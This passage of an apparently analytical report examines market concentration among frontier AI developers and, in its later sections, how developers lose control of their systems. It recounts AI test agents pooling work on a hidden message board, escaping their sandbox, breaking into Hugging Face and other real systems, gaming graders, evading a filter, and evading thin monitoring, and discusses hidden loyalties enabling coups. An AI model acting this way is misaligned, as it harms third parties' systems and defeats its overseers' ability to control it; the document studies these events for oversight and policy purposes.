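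If Anthropic and OpenAI were the whole market, Anthropic would have 63 per cent of it, and the HHI would be about 5,300. A year earlier, OpenAI had about 70 per cent and the HHI was about 5,900. The index fell only slightly even though Anthropic overtook OpenAI, so it is a poor measure of how secure a leader is.

The real HHI is lower, because this calculation leaves out Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers. If five other companies earned $2 billion each, the HHI would be about 3,000. The two companies also count revenue differently. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news article, Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some of them. Even if OpenAI's method cut Anthropic's revenue by a fifth, the two-company HHI would fall only to about 5,100, so the missing companies affect the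 HHI more than the accounting does.

Other measures give different results. Világgazdaság's *A semmiből jött, de totálisan felforgatta az AI-piacot* (2026) reports figures from Ramp, a provider of business payment cards that tracks how many American firms pay for AI. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studies consumers, using card transactions from 174 million Americans. The investor Tunguz has published token counts from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach many companies' models through one account.

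| Measure | Date | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the two largest sellers that report it | July–September 2026 | Anthropic $17bn, OpenAI $10bn | Every other developer |
| American firms that pay | May 2026 | Anthropic 41%, OpenAI 39.5% | How much each firm pays |
| American consumers who pay | April 2026 | OpenAI 2.4%, Anthropic 0.5% | Free users and businesses |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | June 2026 | Open-weight 69.1%, closed 30.9% | Most of the market, and the price of each token |

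The Ramp percentages are not market shares, because a firm can pay both companies. Only 54 per cent of firms paid for any AI service, so at least 26.5 per cent, or about half of those that paid, must have paid both. A year earlier, 12.9 per cent paid Anthropic and 38.7 per cent paid OpenAI, so the proportion of firms paying Anthropic more than tripled while the proportion paying OpenAI barely changed.

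Egan and colleagues find that OpenAI's large lead among consumers gives it little power over prices. Only 20 to 45 per cent of a provider's paying customers are still paying a year later, and switching rises around major model releases, so even a provider with a large share has to keep winning new customers. The researchers add that a company could gain market power if it built a model its rivals could not match.

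Closed models have a larger share of OpenRouter when measured by revenue than by tokens. In an earlier five-month study described by MIT Sloan, they had close to 80 per cent of the tokens and nearly 96 per cent of the revenue, because they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models cost 23 cents. By June, open-weight models had most of the tokens, but if prices had stayed the same, closed models would still have received about 78 per cent of the revenue. Frank Nagle, one of the study's researchers, points out that OpenRouter's users are more willing than most to use open models.

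### What it costs to stay at the front

Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). This is much more than the totals reported when the prospectus first appeared. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that the first version left the table of contractual obligations blank, and that Anthropic expects it could pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts without fixed amounts.

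Much of the money is not due for years, and some payments run until 2045. In the year to September 2027, $70.7 billion is due. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October. Sales at that rate would cover the year's payments and leave about $10 billion for everything else. A newcomer without customers would have to raise the full $70.7 billion from investors.

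Reaching the frontier of AI development used to be much cheaper. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it got there by spending only about $10 billion more than it earned. That figure is a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend now, when its rivals have so much more compute.

New companies also pay more for the same chips. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that compute bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, and largely blamed this for its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million. A start-up that cannot commit to paying for ten years would presumably pay the higher price.

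The ages of the leading companies suggest that entry has become harder. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Alibaba had all started work on large models by the end of 2023. Younger companies, some of them well funded, have not joined this group, but catching up takes time, so this is only moderate evidence that they cannot.

### Suppliers that are also owners and rivals

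Concentration is greater further up the supply chain. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design most of the specialised chips that developers use, some of them jointly with cloud companies. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the most advanced ones. A 90 per cent market share would by itself produce an HHI of 8,100.

Several of these suppliers also own part of their customers. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* lists seven companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately alongside the public sale: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. That is more than a third of what Anthropic must pay for its commitments in the following year, and some of it will presumably return to the same companies. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the think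 tank Center for a New American Security, warns that such circular financing may increase concentration. A chip company can support a customer this way but has no reason to do the same for a start-up that may never place a large order.

Amazon has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. It invested $5 billion immediately and may invest up to $25 billion, and the deal includes over $100 billion of cloud spending, according to *AI alliances abroad are concentrating power and deepening India’s strategic dependence*, an opinion article in Financial Express. The article argues that such alliances have much the same effect as mergers, although competition law mostly deals with outright takeovers.

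Anthropic also rents compute from companies that sell competing models. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that Anthropic expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and up to $120.5 billion on SpaceXAI and Nvidia compute. Google or SpaceXAI could in principle raise its prices or give its own models priority when chips are short. But Anthropic has several suppliers and long contracts, and a supplier that drove it away would lose a very large customer.

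Google's position may soften competition in another way. If a customer switches from Gemini to Claude, Google loses a sale but earns something from renting chips to Anthropic and from its stake in the company, so it has less reason to undercut Anthropic than an unconnected rival would. An HHI that counts Google and Anthropic as separate companies does not include this effect. Anthropic states in its prospectus that the partners mostly hold shares without votes, so they have little formal say in its decisions, and their influence comes from the contracts.

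### The lead changes but the leaders stay

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. That would be hard to reconcile with a technical monopoly, but the count partly reflects release timing. Two equally good developers that each release a model every six months, three months apart, would trade the lead four times a year. Measurement error can also create or hide a change when two models have almost the same score.

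Economists call a market contestable if an outsider can enter quickly and leave without losing much money. In such a market, the threat of entry restrains even a monopolist. Frontier AI developers compete with each other, but their market is not contestable in this sense. A developer that loses the lead still has its chips, staff and customers, and can try again with its next release. An outsider would have to buy or build all of this first, and could not recover most of the cost if it failed. The pressure on OpenAI's prices therefore comes mainly from Anthropic and Google, and would weaken if the existing companies began to cooperate.

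Open-weight models are a partial exception. They trail the best closed models by about four months on Epoch's index, or about five points at the recent rate of progress. The gap is probably larger when measured against the models that leading developers use internally before release. Any company can download an open-weight model and sell a service based on it, which limits what the leaders can charge for abilities that open models have matched, but not for newer ones. This limit depends on a few developers continuing to pay for training and give away the result. If they stopped, the existing copies would keep working but would soon be out of date.

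The speed at which AI developers overtake each other creates a problem for regulators. *Competition in Generative AI*, a policy paper from the European think tank cep, notes that competition investigations traditionally take three to five years, during which companies' positions can reverse several times. At the pace on Epoch's index, the lead would change about 20 times during a three-year case. An authority trying to prove that one developer was dominant might have to start again with another. Chip and cloud suppliers' positions have probably changed less, so an investigation into them would be less likely to be out of date when it ended.

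### Korinek and Vipra on scale

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra explain how fierce competition could end in concentration. In late 2024, *Neural Network Effects*, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's summary of their working paper, counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4. Prices were so low that, according to some observers, the leading developers barely covered the cost of answering customers' requests. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which rivals undercut each other until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer.

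A developer that charges such a price cannot recover its training costs. Suppose training costs each developer $10 billion a year, and competition leaves the whole market with only $15 billion a year after the cost of serving customers. One company could make a profit, but two companies splitting the market equally would each lose $2.5 billion a year. The price war ends when one of them runs out of money, merges or finds customers willing to pay more.

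Korinek and Vipra identify several more forces that favour large or early companies. One model can serve many industries, which spreads its cost. Leading companies secure scarce chips, data and researchers. Better models attract users whose data improve the next model, and people used to one system may not want to learn another. Cloud companies that own or finance developers can deny resources to other developers. They think these forces could tip the market towards monopoly or oligopoly, but in 2024 they could describe this only as a risk.

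Some of the forces look weaker two years later. Consumers show little reluctance to switch, and most leave within a year. The evidence for businesses is less clear. Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. They may be spending more because they feel locked in or just because they like the product.

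The data loop also seems to explain little of Anthropic's rise. Egan and colleagues note that AI companies generally do not train on business customers' data, and that only about 20 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from consumers. Anthropic still overtook OpenAI, which had many more consumers and so should have benefited more from the loop. But OpenAI might have been further behind without its consumer data, and developers can learn from how businesses use a product without training on what they type.

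It has also become less clear that the cost structure favours large companies. Korinek and Vipra describe the running cost of a trained model as relatively low. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion, or 55 per cent of its revenue, on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The figure does not separate training from answering customers. The larger the share spent on answering customers, the smaller a large company's advantage, since that cost grows with every sale.

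Korinek and Vipra's argument about fixed costs and scarce inputs has better support. The long contracts for chips and the losses are both what they would predict. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*. It had recently completed the first $11 billion of a new funding round, enough to cover about three months of losses at that rate, although part of an operating loss may not involve cash. Investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion at the time. For now, OpenAI's place in the market depends on continued funding from investors, who show no sign of stopping.

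### Does a lead compound?

So far, every technical lead has been temporary. Korinek and Vipra also discuss recursive self-improvement, which could make a lead last because the leader may improve faster simply by being ahead.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that capabilities are doubling roughly every four months. In terms of METR's time horizon, a company with a four-month lead therefore has a model that can handle tasks about twice as long as its rival's model can. If both companies keep the same pace, this gap stays the same. If the leader alone works 25 per cent faster, it gains 3.75 doublings in a year while its rival gains three, so the gap grows from one doubling to 1.75, or a factor of about 3.4.

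| During the year | Gap at the end | Time the follower would need to close it if the leader stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the same pace | 2.0-fold | 4 months |
| Leader works 25% faster | 3.4-fold | 7 months |
| Leader works 25% faster, but the follower can always copy what the leader had four months earlier | 2.4-fold | 5 months |
| Leader works 25% faster for six months, then 50% faster | 4.4-fold | 8.5 months |
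| Leader works twice as fast | 16-fold | 16 months |

A modest advantage in speed therefore creates a moderate lead in a year, and rivals cancel much of it by copying. A lead becomes overwhelming only if the speed advantage is large or keeps growing. With a 16-fold gap in task length, one model could work for one day and the other for more than two weeks.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI research done by AI. Pistillo and colleagues report its estimate that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models judged who was leading, so the exact percentage is doubtful. In November, the company reported that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code merged into its codebase. OpenAI uses a different measure, 5.7 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday by a human,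 so the two companies' figures cannot show which is ahead.

They also do not show how much faster the work is going. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI does 26 days' worth of it ten times faster. The project now takes 76.6 days, so the company works about 31 per cent faster. Even if those 26 days took no time, the gain would be only 35 per cent, because people would still need 74 days for the rest. Under Amdahl's law, the slowest parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the others, so later steps in automation add more speed than earlier ones. Automating 90 per cent of the work completely would make the company ten times as fast, and automating 95 per cent would make it 20 times as fast.

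METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is the closest thing to a direct measurement. Pistillo and colleagues describe the company's internal AI as a likely contributor, but Anthropic also had more staff and compute. The estimate covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether the company sped up more than its rivals, as it would have to do to gain on them.

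### Whether the loop sustains itself

Research also gets harder as people find the easy improvements. Whether a loop keeps going depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose that AI does all the research and that each doubling of research effort produces half a doubling in the AI's ability to do research. An initial doubling leads to further gains of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a doubling, and so on, which never total more than one extra doubling. If each doubling of effort instead produces one and a half doublings in ability, the next rounds bring 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 doublings, and progress accelerates until something else stops it.

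Compute could be the bottleneck, because AI researchers still need chips to run their experiments. A thousand extra agents are of little use if they all have to wait for the same data centre. The loop would then favour the company with the most compute over the one with the best model, and the lead might pass to Google or another company that owns data centres.

A self-sustaining loop could also make an existing lead matter much more without making it any longer. Suppose research becomes five times as fast once a model reaches a certain level, and the leader gets there four months before its rival. In those months the leader gains five doublings instead of one. When the rival reaches the same level, it speeds up too and remains four months behind, but the gap is now 32-fold instead of twofold. A lead that customers would ordinarily hardly notice could then decide who controls the technology.

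Much depends on whether the leader can keep its methods secret during those months. Staff change jobs, rivals can train on a model's answers if the company sells access to it, and someone could steal the weights. The leader could stop selling access, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

The top place on Epoch's index changed often up to June 2026, so the record shows no runaway lead. That is weak evidence about the future, since AI led very little of Anthropic's research until that spring. Companies that believe in the loop may also race before anyone has confirmed it, even if it turns out to be weak. Pistillo and colleagues quote an industry prediction that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself", and they argue that this gives companies more to lose by holding back.

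### Lobbying and dependence on a few companies

Market shares are also a poor guide to political power. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to gain or lose. Five developers can agree on a position about copyright or power lines more easily than millions of writers or electricity customers can. By this argument, an industry with few companies has political influence out of proportion to its size, even if those companies compete fiercely for sales.

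Competition limits AI developers' political influence when they want different things. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about whether companies or governments should lead any slowdown, and politicians could use each company's arguments against the other. But developers share an interest in cheap electricity, fast permits and government contracts, and competition gives the public little protection there. Critics also accuse leading developers of supporting safety rules that burden smaller rivals.

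A government can also come to depend on a developer. CNAS warns that if one provider became too big to fail, the government might lose some of its power to protect national security. An official who wants to punish a company for a dangerous release would hesitate if the army and the tax office relied on its model. Anthropic's contracts create a similar financial problem. Suppliers are building data centres, with money from lenders, partly because Anthropic has promised to pay about $900 billion, so its failure would hurt many other companies as well as its own shareholders.

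Governments can also gain power when developers depend on them. The US government controls exports of advanced chips and can speed up or block data centre construction. A developer that cannot proceed without government permission may have less power over officials than its revenue suggests. Countries without their own developers have fewer ways to apply this kind of pressure. The opinion article in Financial Express argues that India's reliance on a few foreign companies exposes it to economic and strategic risks, because access to large-scale compute at home is limited.

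### Coups with the help of AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a more extreme danger, that a small group could use AI to seize a country. Until now, this has required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, police and officials, and their refusal has often stopped coups. If AI systems could do their jobs, a small group would no longer need them.

The paper identifies three things that would make this easier. First, a head of state or company leader could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law or the institution. Second, someone could train a hidden loyalty into a system that others believe is neutral, and the system might pass that loyalty on when it helps train its successors. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to AI abilities such as planning, hacking and weapons design, giving them an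 advantage over everyone who might resist.

Competition matters most for the third danger. In ordinary times, a company with a four-month lead has rivals with nearly the same abilities, and the government can turn to them for help. A company with a 32-fold lead might have no comparable rival. Concentration of power inside a company also matters, and the HHI doesn't measure it. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust that appoints most of the board. The voting rules that protect the company from impatient shareholders therefore also make outsiders depend heavily on the founders' character.

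A coup requires physical force, which is a strong reason to doubt that AI could enable one in the next year or two. Even a model that plans brilliantly needs weapons, vehicles and buildings. People control most of these today, and armies are slow to hand them over to new technology. An army could also buy from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's models could not reach all of its systems. The case against a coup gets weaker as armies automate.

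Another objection is that a hidden loyalty would be hard to keep secret, because many employees work on training a frontier model and one of them might notice and tell the authorities. But this protection also weakens as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people see each step.

The argument as a whole is a chain of plausible steps with no historical case to test it, so nobody can estimate its probability with much confidence. It could hold even if a company's leaders are not unusually wicked today, because they would only need an opportunity that no previous generation of executives or politicians has had.

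Having more companies would not necessarily reduce this danger. If ten developers had systems capable of supporting a coup, no single group would have exclusive access, but ten groups of insiders might attempt one. Spreading these systems across developers helps if the other nine can and would stop the one that tries, but it helps less if the first attempt succeeds before anyone notices.

### Is rivalry the cause?

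Even if power is concentrating, rivalry may not be responsible. Four causes are easy to confuse, and they call for different responses.

Economies of scale would limit the number of developers even without intense competition. If building a useful model costs a fixed $10 billion a year and customers pay $40 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, at most four equal companies can break even. If the market doubles, eight can. If economies of scale were the only limit, a growing market should therefore attract new companies.

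Rivalry can cancel that effect. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton showed that when companies compete by spending more on quality or advertising, their spending rises with the size of the market. If each of the four companies responds to the doubled market by spending $20 billion, there is still room for only four. The companies' own spending decisions then create the entry barrier, which would be lower if they stopped trying to outspend each other.

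Anthropic's accounts offer a rough test of whether escalation is raising the cost of competing. In the first half of 2026, its spending on compute was nearly four times what it had been a year earlier, while its revenue was 14 times as high. The cost of competing therefore grew much more slowly than the market, which fits simple economies of scale better than escalation. The pattern reversed in the third quarter, when revenue rose by 47 per cent from the previous quarter and operating expenses rose by 65 per cent, although $2 billion of those expenses came from charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. The commitments of $900 billion suggest that Anthropic expects to spend much more. One company's accounts over a few quarters cannot settle the question, and costs would also rise if the technology simply needed more compute to improve.

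Mergers and alliances are a third cause of concentration. Unlike scale, a merger raises concentration at once, and a regulator can prevent it. In AI, the important deals have mostly been investments and supply contracts. Rivalry is part of the reason for these deals, since developers accept money from suppliers to get chips before their competitors do. But a cloud company would want a guaranteed customer for its data centres even if that customer had no rivals.

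Regulation can also reduce the number of companies that compete on equal terms. American export controls, imposed for national security reasons, limit the chips available to Chinese developers and so protect American companies from some competitors. If Chinese developers fall further behind, the cause will be at least partly political.

Statistics covering many companies do not separate these causes either. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD paper, finds that where AI innovation is more concentrated, sales tend to be more concentrated too. Innovation may have brought companies more sales, or large companies may have been able to afford more research.

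Competition would concentrate power most directly by forcing developers to drop out, but this has hardly begun among the five leading American developers. All five were still training models in late 2026, despite price cuts and, in OpenAI's case, losses larger than its revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections. A company in an ordinary industry would probably have had to cut back by then.

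Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant companies could absorb their weakened rivals in a financial crash, as happened with the railways. Google and Microsoft could keep paying for data centres with profits from their other businesses, while companies that rely on investors would have to sell themselves or shrink. Anthropic has more cash than most, but according to The Business Times, it warned in its prospectus that some of its suppliers depend on outside finance to build the capacity it has ordered. Competition would be partly to blame for the crash, because it led companies to take on commitments they could meet only if investors stayed confident. But the survivors would owe their position mostly to profits they made from advertising and software before the race began.

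## What each dynamic does to developers' control of their systems

A developer that cannot predict what its systems will do may lose control of them, and an industry with few developers relies on those few to keep control. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) at several companies broke into computers without their developers' authorisation. The developers' reports of these incidents are the best evidence so far of how control fails.

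### From a missed ability to an unauthorised act

In the first causal chain, a model acquires an ability its developer did not foresee. Tests miss the ability, so the developer chooses safeguards suited to a weaker model, and the model then uses the ability in a way nobody authorised. Competition could make this more likely by shortening the tests. It could also discourage strong safeguards, which take time and compute.

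An unexpected ability causes harm through a chain of failures, and stopping any one of them prevents the harm. Safeguards designed for the worst case protect against abilities that testers missed, and a model that reliably follows its instructions does no damage with an ability nobody knows about. A developer can also lose control of a model whose abilities it knows, if it leaves a gap in its safeguards.

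Testing is itself dangerous because developers switch off some safeguards to measure how much harm a model could do without them. The model is therefore least restrained at the stage when its developer knows the least about it. The two best-documented incidents of 2026 both happened during tests of this kind.

### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but the agents could all fetch software from a shared server. They used that server to leave each other messages, and exploited unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.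 They got into Hugging Face's systems using passwords that people had accidentally exposed online and further flaws in the company's software.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They found that the agents could already produce the answers by cheating, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to make the cheating look legitimate. The agents had concluded from a published paper that the marking would check their method, but OpenAI's version of the marking did not, so the attack could not have raised any scores.

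OpenAI was measuring hacking skill and expected to find some, but it had not expected separate agents to pool their work. The company believes this behaviour carried over from training in which it let agents cooperate on the same task. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even given a long time. A developer that tests agents one at a time could therefore forecast each agent's score correctly and still underestimate what a thousand of them can do together.

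But surprise explains the events of May better than those of July. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and later that month an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. OpenAI reports that responders traced it to the ExploitGym test and the message board, and that on-call staff advised against stopping the run. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day. The leaders handling the crash had not realised that the old board existed or understood why it mattered.

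Some of OpenAI's employees had therefore found the behaviour about six weeks before the attack, but the company did not act on the finding. More testing would not have helped much, because the tests had already produced the warning.

The safeguards failed for a different reason. OpenAI used automated monitors to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour on many training runs, but not on this test. Monitoring would not have lowered the scores, though a safeguard that blocked hacking would have spoiled the measurement. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system as of August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitors with hindsight.

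Training also contributed. Attempts to cheat became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and some earned a reward. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original, and training reinforced this behavior. This is why some researchers doubt that tighter security will be enough, as Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports, since it does not remove a model's tendency to look for ways around restrictions.

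Most likely, an unforeseen behaviour started the trouble and poor handling of the warnings let it continue. Haste may have played a part, since OpenAI restarted the tests two days after it began investigating the crash. Its summary of the causes covers misalignment, missing safeguards and slow escalation but not time pressure, though a company has little reason to volunteer that it was in a hurry. A company without rivals could also have misjudged an alert on a Saturday. Staff messages from 27 June and 6 July would be better evidence than either report.

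### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic started searching its own records, and on 30 July it published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April.

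Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environment. The models then got in by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, which required no unforeseen ability. The immediate cause was an ordinary configuration error.

Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. That description fits how the models reached the internet better than what some of them did there. In all four runs of one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then again concluded that everything was simulated. The package ran on 15 real systems. The third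 model, the newest, stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

Three incidents in different settings are too few to show that newer models behave better. In a follow-up, Anthropic put two later models through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. They took harmful actions substantially less often, but still "at concerning rates". They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result does not show what they would do on the real internet.

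The error lasted for months because nobody was looking for it. Anthropic admits that checking every connection beforehand, or watching the test logs as they came in, would have helped. Skipping those checks saves time, which a company racing its competitors would value, but nothing in Anthropic's account indicates that anyone skipped them for that reason. Misunderstandings with contractors also happen in industries where companies aren't racing.

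### Other incidents

The access to an Australian government portal is much harder to classify. Pistillo and colleagues cite it under a BBC News headline that described a "rogue" OpenAI agent as having "infiltrated" a government website. The headline doesn't establish the cause. An agent could get into a portal through a flaw nobody knew about, which would suggest an unexpected ability, or through an exposed password or a page that should have been locked, which would suggest carelessness. It would also matter whether OpenAI had meant the agent to be online at all, and whether its staff had seen similar behaviour before.

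In September, an OpenAI agent got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Pistillo and colleagues report that a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but that the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI had noticed the problem far sooner than in the summer, but was now slow to stop the run. In August it had announced that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If that rule applied here, staff took about five times longer than the rule allowed.

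Pistillo and colleagues also cite news reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies and that a Meta system hacked one. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major developers. The incidents happened to leaders and followers alike. If they had happened only to companies hurrying to catch up, rivalry would be a more obvious cause. One would expect the actual pattern if the technology were the main cause, but also if the race put pressure on everyone. These explanations are hard to separate because there is no frontier developer without rivals to use as a comparison.

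### Human review slows a developer down

Competition probably weakens control more through everyday delegation than through dramatic decisions to skip a test. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Removing the waits would cut a 100-minute session to 20 minutes. The whole company would gain less, since one person can supervise several sessions at once, but a developer that insists on human approval still works more slowly than a less careful rival can.

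People already check very little of what AI agents do. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. That is between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts on the company's most-used internal platform. Reading so few may be a sensible use of staff if the monitors are good, because most transcripts are harmless. But the monitors are AI systems too, and may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch. Developers have let outsiders test the monitors by planting faults for the monitors to find. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a similar test of the human reviewers.

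A sudden burst of flags would be worse, because reading 5,000 flagged transcripts from a single incident at 50 a week would take almost two years. Staff would work faster in an emergency, but the July agents took only five days to get from a new message board to Hugging Face's production systems and then back to attacking OpenAI's own.

Delegation could also make future systems less predictable. If a model with an undetected fault helps train and test its successor, the successor may inherit the fault and the tests may not reveal it. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". Nobody has observed a full cycle, but one of its conditions, tests that miss faults, already exists. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

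A monopolist would also want to spend less on reviewers, but it could test the alternatives first because no one would overtake it in the meantime. Rivalry most plausibly weakens control by pushing developers to cut reviewers before they have done that testing, which can happen even if no one panics about a competitor's launch.

### The case for fewer developers

The second causal chain starts with concentration. As developers merge, fail or fall behind, fewer of them decide how the most capable systems are built and used, and control of those systems depends more on how well those few decide.

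The main argument that concentration helps control is that it gives the leading developer more time. OpenAI says that its safety work after the July incident came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". A company far ahead of its rivals could accept the same delays without risking its position. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. A monopolist could take that time without anyone else's agreement, but nothing would require it to do so.

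A large developer could also spend its safety budget more efficiently. Five companies that each spend $1 billion on monitoring may solve the same problem five times, while one company with $5 billion could solve it once and move on to the next. This assumes that the large company would spend as much as the five combined and that its first solution works. Five teams are more likely to try different approaches, so some duplication is worth paying for when nobody knows which approach is right.

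Agreement also gets easier with fewer developers, because fewer pairs have to trust each other to keep their word. Five developers form ten such pairs, while two form only one. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. That problem would disappear if there were only one company, but coordination between countries would still be difficult. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a US government commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach human-level AI. A government with that aim might push its only frontier developer to hurry even without a commercial rival.

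### An illustration with five developers

The numbers in this example are invented. They concern something worse than the incidents of 2026, which Pistillo and colleagues classify as losses of control that people could still contain, though at a high cost.

Suppose each of five developers has a 2 per cent chance a year of a serious loss of control, and that their failures are independent. The chance that all five avoid one for a year is 0.98⁵, or 90.4 per cent, so the chance of at least one failure is 9.6 per cent. A single developer is safer than the five together only if its own chance is below 9.6 per cent, so it could be more than four times as likely to fail as any one of them and still pose less risk to the public than the group.

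Having one developer instead of five reduces the risk only if that developer does less dangerous work than the five would together, or does it more carefully. If it took over the other four companies' work and ran all their training and tests with the same care, the chance of failure would still be 9.6 per cent.

The threshold also depends on how the size of a failure affects the harm. If a loss of control anywhere would be a catastrophe for everyone, 9.6 per cent is the right threshold. But if the harm depends on how many systems are affected, and each of the five developers runs a fifth of them, then on average 2 per cent of the industry's systems would fail each year. A single developer running all of them would have to keep its own chance of failure at or below 2 per cent to do as well.

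Shared flaws change the result again. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated if important institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. Developers may also buy the same software or hire the same testing company. In the middle row of the table, each developer has a 1 per cent chance of failing because of a flaw that affects all five at once, and about a 1 per cent chance of failing because of a flaw of its own.

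| Where each developer's 2% risk comes from | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all five fail in the same year | Average number that fail, if any do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own flaws only | 9.6% | About 1 in 300 million | 1.04 |
| Half its own, half shared | 5.9% | 1% | 1.7 |
| Shared flaws only | 2% | 2% | 5 |

As the developers share more flaws, years with a failure become rarer but much worse. For this risk, five companies with exactly the same weakness count as one, so a single developer would have to keep its chance of failure below 2 per cent to be safer than they are. Four other developers are almost always available to help contain the damage when failures are independent, but with a shared flaw there may be nobody left with a comparable system that still works.

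A failure spread from one model to another on a small scale in OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the shared server without repeating the original break-in. If one company ran every frontier model on the same infrastructure, a breach by one model could more easily spread to all of them.

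The example also treats the risk as fixed, but developers learn from each other's accidents. If a failure at one company led the other four to halve their risk, the chance that at least one of them would fail in the following year would drop from 7.8 to 3.9 per cent. A single developer could learn only from its own failures, and its first might be one that nobody recovers from.

### The loss of outside checks

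Outsiders played a large part in uncovering the 2026 incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. It linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, when the passwords it had found matched those Hugging Face knew were stolen.

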